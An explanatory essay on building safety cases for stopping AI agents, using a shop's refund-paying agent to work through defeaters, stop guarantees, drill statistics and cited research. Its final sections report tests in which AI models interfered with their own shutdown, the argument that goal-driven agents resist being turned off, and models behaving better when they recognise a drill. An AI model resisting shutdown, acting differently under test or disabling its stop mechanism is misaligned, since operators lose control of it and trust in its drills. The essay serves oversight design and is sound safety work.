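The law mostly lets companies decide what to prove about their stop buttons. The shop could decide this in a safety case for its refund desk, and the claims it chooses will determine which tests are worth running.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four parts of a safety case: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that explain why the system meets them, evidence that supports the arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the arguments hold. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise, so missing evidence counts against the developer.

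A good case also records its own weak points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt any part of a case. Suppose the shop claims that its stop button prevents late refunds, and offers 50 successful drills as evidence:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, the payment provider's records show a refund that it accepted after a stop.
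- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the program that logged the drills crashed whenever one failed.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If the payment agent was idle in all 50 drills, the results are accurate but irrelevant to refunds in progress.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented claim that a developer can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support it, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown. Together they imply the seven-day limit only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state that condition as a separate claim so that a reviewer can challenge it. A successful test of the emergency protocol supports the shutdown step, and the defeater is evidence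 that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. The shop's drills would have a similar weakness if the staff always knew when one was coming.

### What published safety cases cover

The early safety case templates for AI contain little about stopping a system. Buhl and colleagues' sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and, if true, means nobody needs to stop it. The refund desk can't use this argument, because an agent that can pay customers could pay the wrong ones. *Safety Cases* (2024) collects sixteen arguments that a developer could combine. It rates each for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

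Some later work relies more on stopping. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. They claim that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise, in an extreme case by restricting access. Because a correction can take a month, which is a placeholder figure, the developer's tests have to forecast the risk a month ahead. The same reasoning applies to agents, so a developer that needs longer to stop them also needs earlier warning.

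*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that safety cases include emergency response plans, as the US nuclear regulator requires before it licenses a power plant. A company's promise to prepare such plans is weaker evidence than a tested plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Anthropic's incident procedures at 50%. The company had promised to develop and rehearse procedures, but described few of the actions it would take.

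In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. This matters for a stop button because a developer can withdraw a model while the surrounding software keeps sending refund orders. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the safety case would stay valid and which observations would invalidate it.

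Ordinary mistakes can cause severe harm too. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to what an agent deployment needs. Its companion report on agents calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It says the stop mechanism should work outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it. But the report leaves to future work how to retire agents, including how to revoke credentials, end sub-agents and background tasks, and preserve audit evidence. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticise safety cases for the most capable models for concentrating on the decision to deploy and giving little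 attention to the rest of a system's life.

### Nine guarantees for an agent deployment

A safety case for agents therefore needs more specific guarantees about stopping. A test could disprove each guarantee in the table. The times are examples, and the last column gives the defeater to look for first.

| Guarantee | Evidence | Likely defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Final record: once a run's status is final, no request can change it. | tests in which completion and cancellation collide | the server checks the status in one step and writes it in another |
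| Forced stop: within 10 seconds, none of the run's processes is executing, even if the agent ignores every request. | the kernel's count of live processes, in drills with an uncooperative agent | part of the run is on another machine |
| Descendants: the stop ends every sub-agent, process and scheduled job that the run started. | an independent search for leftover work after each drill | an agent started work that never entered the register |
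| No late effects: once the dashboard shows "stopped", no protected service accepts an effect from the run. | the service's own log, in drills with delayed and queued orders | an effect takes a path around the fence |
| Authority: within 60 seconds, every credential that the run held or passed on stops working. | attempts to use each credential at each service | a gateway still accepts a stored permission |
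| No restart: nothing resumes the work until a named person authorises a new run. | drills that trigger schedules, queues, resets and backups | the same job returns under a new identifier |
| Safe state: after a stop at any step, people can leave the system overnight without harm. | forced stops at every step, then a check of all records | two actions that the test treats as one step can fail separately |
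| Unknown: if evidence is missing, the dashboard never shows "stopped". | drills that cut off a service or hold back its reply | a timeout routine writes "stopped" |
| Logs: the records needed to reconstruct the run survive the stop, and the agent can't alter them. | a reconstruction of a drill from the logs alone | a clean-up program deletes the session |

To test the forced stop, the shop needs a program that doesn't exit when asked, such as one that ignores every signal it can. If the testers use the real payment agent and it exits as soon as they ask, the test won't show what happens when the agent fails to exit.

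The program that checks the results should be independent of the agents and of the software that carries out the stop. Lu recommends protecting the checking program's criteria and records from both, and repeating the check whenever a relevant part of the configuration changes. A successful check shows only that the conditions it covered were met.

The rule about "unknown" protects the other guarantees, because a timeout recorded as "stopped" would count as false evidence for all of them.

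### Matching the guarantees to the stakes

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, explain that a safety case should contain more detailed arguments and evidence when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. Few deployments need all nine guarantees in their strictest form. A reasonable division might be:

| Guarantee | Read-only assistant | Agent that moves money | Agent that runs infrastructure |
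|---|---|---|---|
| Final record | yes | yes | yes |
| Forced stop | within minutes | within seconds | within seconds, once a trusted controller has taken over |
| Descendants | yes | yes | yes |
| No late effects | unnecessary | at every payment service | at every control interface |
| Authority | ends when credentials expire | ends within a minute | ends within seconds |
| No restart | unnecessary | yes | yes |
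| Safe state | almost any state is safe | consistent payment records | a physical state that engineers have defined and tested |
| Unknown | yes | yes | yes |
| Logs | ordinary logs | logs that the agent can't alter | the same, with a copy at another site |

The first column is lenient because a read-only assistant that restarts by mistake only wastes computing time. But "read-only" has to describe the assistant's permissions, not its instructions. An assistant that can read customer records and open web pages can leak a customer's address by including it in a request to an outside site, so it needs the guarantee against late effects even though it can't edit anything.

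For an agent that moves money, the shop can calculate how fast the stop must be:

`longest acceptable delay = tolerable loss / rate of loss`

A payment agent that wrongly refunds $240 every two seconds loses $120 a second. If the shop can tolerate a loss of $1,200, the agent must stop within 10 seconds. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so it would have had to stop trading within about six seconds to keep its loss below $1 million.

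The delay includes the time it takes someone to notice the problem. If the operator needs five minutes to spot the wrong refunds, the shop loses $36,000 before anyone presses the button. Even an instant stop can't prevent that loss, so the safety case also needs a claim about detection, or a limit on refunds that works without an operator.

### A fragment for the refund desk

Suppose that the shop has installed a gate like Khan's SoundGate and given it the only payment token that the refund desk uses. The gate sends each refund order itself and keeps a permanent list of refused refunds. One part of the safety case could look like this:

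- Scope: the four agents, the background service, the gate and one payment provider, as configured on 1 December. The case lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the model, a tool, the framework or the provider's interface changes.
- Main claim: once the dashboard shows "stopped" for a run, the provider will accept no further refund from the agents for that customer order, unless a named person authorises a new run.
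- Claim A: the agents' refund orders can reach the provider only through the gate. Evidence: the provider rejected test orders that the agents sent directly, and every refund on the provider's list matches an entry in the gate's log or an employee's record. Defeater: a developer has given the agents a second token for a new tool.
- Claim B: the gate sends no order for a run after it has recorded a stop. Evidence: 300 drills with frozen workers, queued orders and late approvals. Defeater: the gate runs on two servers, and one learns of the stop late.
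- Claim C: the dashboard shows "stopped" only after the gate has recorded the stop and the provider has accepted or refused every order sent before it. Evidence: in drills with delayed replies, the dashboard stayed at "unknown". Defeater: the provider's test system behaves differently from its live system.
- Claim D: after a stop, the gate refuses refunds from other runs for the same customer order unless a named person has authorised them. Evidence: the hourly job, the queue, a reset and a restored backup all failed to produce a refund in drills. Defeater: one parcel has two order numbers.
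- Argument: by claim A, a late refund would have to come from the gate. Claim B rules out an order that the gate sends for the stopped run after the stop. Claim C rules out an unsettled order from before the stop, and claim D rules out an order from another run. These are the only possibilities.

The fragment doesn't cover the confirmation email, which needs its own claims about the outgoing queue and the mail server.

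Claim C may be inconvenient because, if an order gets lost on its way to the provider, the dashboard could show "unknown" until someone phones the provider and settles the matter. A shop that can't accept this could ask the provider to enforce an expiry time on each order.

Some risk will remain, and somebody has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues describe how, in established safety work, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the owner is expected to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At the refund desk, the head of payments might accept that a second token could go unnoticed for a day, because a daily comparison with the provider's list would reveal its use.

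Small doubts about individual claims also add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that for a fragment with seven parts, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. If the shop is 98% confident in each of its four claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 92% confident in the main claim.

### How often will the stop fail?

A record of perfect drills still leaves room for failure. If a stop fails with probability `p`, the chance of `n` successful drills in a row is `(1 − p)^n`. The 95% upper bound is the value of `p` at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 30 or more drills it is close to:

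`upper bound ≈ 3 / n`

After 30 drills without a failure, the stop could still fail up to 10% of the time, and after 300, up to 1%. (Khan's bound for 300 runs is slightly higher, at 1.3%, probably because the method is more cautious.) If one of the 300 drills fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Once the shop has fixed the fault, it should start counting again because the system has changed.

At one drill a week, 300 drills take almost six years. An automated test could run them overnight, but if each drill stops the same agent at the same step, the shop has in effect repeated one drill 300 times. The drills need to vary the step, the machine, the workload and the fault.

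A stop function that works today can also break without anyone noticing, for example when an update renames a queue. Let `λ` be the rate at which such hidden failures occur and `T` the time between tests. Immediately after a successful test, the function works. Just before the next test, the chance that it has broken is about `λT`. An emergency could come at any point between the two, so on average:

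`chance of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2`

Suppose a hidden failure occurs once a year on average. With monthly tests, the stop would fail in about 4% of emergencies. Weekly tests reduce this to about 1% and daily tests to about 0.14%. The approximation works only when `λT` is small. With yearly tests, it gives 50%, but the exact figure is about 37%.

The formula also assumes that the test detects every hidden failure. Suppose the weekly drill misses a fifth of them, such as a new payment tool that bypasses the gate, and only a yearly audit finds them. The failures the drill can detect then contribute 0.8%, and the others about 10%. Running the drill daily would barely improve the total, but a drill that also searched for new payment tools would improve it greatly.

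A second stop mechanism helps less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests, because one fault can disable both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering whether several failures could share a cause. If the gate and the forced process stop each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail once in 10,000 stops. But if a tenth of each mechanism's failures come from a shared cause, such as a network fault that cuts off the dashboard, both fail about once in 1,000.

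All these calculations assume that future emergencies will resemble past drills, and agents make that assumption less reliable. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance relies on a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that autonomous AI systems challenge all three. The payment agent may get a new model, save new memories or find an unexpected way to use a tool, and the earlier drills would then be evidence about a different system.

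How much of the old evidence the shop can keep is open to debate. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a strict rule that evidence from one deployment doesn't transfer to another. Lu hopes that teams can reuse evidence about shared infrastructure and check only what differs, but leaves the conditions for reuse to future research. When the refund desk changes models, it could reasonably keep its results for the kernel's forced stop, because the kernel works the same way whatever the model does. It should repeat any drill whose result depends on which tools the agent uses and what work it starts.

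Running more drills also won't make them representative of emergencies. An operator is most likely to press stop when an agent is misbehaving or under an attacker's influence, which is also when the agent is most likely to have started work that nobody recorded. A capable model may also recognise a drill and behave better than usual. The shop should therefore have someone try to make the stop fail. Those attempts can reveal faults, but they aren't a random sample of emergencies, so the shop can't use them in the `3 / n` formula.

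Many safety specialists distrust numbers of this kind. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 19 practitioners were asked about numerical measures of confidence in safety cases; 13 were negative and one was positive. The formulas are more useful for choosing a test interval or comparing two designs than for proving that a stop is 99% reliable.

### Can the case rely on a willing agent?

A team can also measure whether a model stops when asked. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and observes whether the agent halts. The request carries a digital signature that the agent can check. Without the signature, testers couldn't tell whether an agent that carried on was unwilling to stop or had mistaken the request for an attacker's text.

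In some tests, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to a common argument, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these can outweigh its reason to keep running. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers by default from what it prefers after a request. For example, a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk may still drop it when told to.

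Thorstad also finds the test evidence limited. The most comprehensive study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. When the models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13. In a follow-up by another team, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the tests, which is Thorstad's main concern, but they are weaker reasons to trust a payment agent. The refund desk needs a forced stop even if Thorstad is right, because the tested models date from 2025 and an operator in a hurry may not give clear instructions. An agent that would comply can also be stuck in a network call when the request to stop arrives, or lose the request when its runtime summarises the conversation.

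Thorstad also argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a "safety tax" by reducing the agents' performance. A forced stop doesn't reduce performance in this way because it doesn't change the model.

An agent's willingness to stop is still useful, because a willing agent can finish its ledger entry before it exits and may stop even if the forced mechanism has failed. Willingness can count in the safety case as an extra layer of protection, but it should not count as evidence for the forced stop or for the guarantee against late effects. The agent also must not have permission to alter the stop mechanism. If the payment agent has administrator rights on its own machine, it could disable the forced stop, so the safety case would still depend on its willingness.

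### Cost, opaque services and hidden paths

All this may cost a small shop more than a few wrong refunds, mostly because of the staff time involved. Khan's gate added only about a millisecond to each change, but the review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, spread across six people. A review of that size would be far out of proportion for a desk that loses $240 at a time.

A safety case may also create paperwork without improving safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that safety cases lack robust evidence of effectiveness. They also cite a review, conducted after a British military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, that highlighted how a safety case can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise. For the refund desk, a two-page case with regular drills would be better than a long document that nobody tests. The shop could also limit its losses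 by keeping only $2,000 in the account that pays refunds. That limit would hold even if every stop mechanism failed, though honest customers would have to wait whenever the account was empty.

Zhu and Wang proved that no one can establish that a service's work has ended if the service offers no fence, enforced deadline or reliable record. More drills by the shop won't change this. The safety case should name each such outside service, exclude it from the main claim and describe the worst thing it could do after a stop. At the translation company, that is probably one mistaken email. If it were a $50,000 transfer, the shop should perform the final step itself or not delegate the job.

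The last objection is that nobody can prove that every effect passes through the gate. As evidence, the shop can show that it keeps the payment token inside the gate, which prevents most bypasses, and that it compares the provider's list with its own records, which detects any that occur. If 10,000 refunds all match, then by the `3 / n` rule probably at most about 0.03% bypass the gate, although an attacker who finds a new path could quickly exceed that rate.

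This comparison works because the provider lists every refund it has paid. The shop has no such list for email, since its agents might reach a mail service that the shop doesn't know about, so its claim about late emails has to be weaker than its claim about late refunds.
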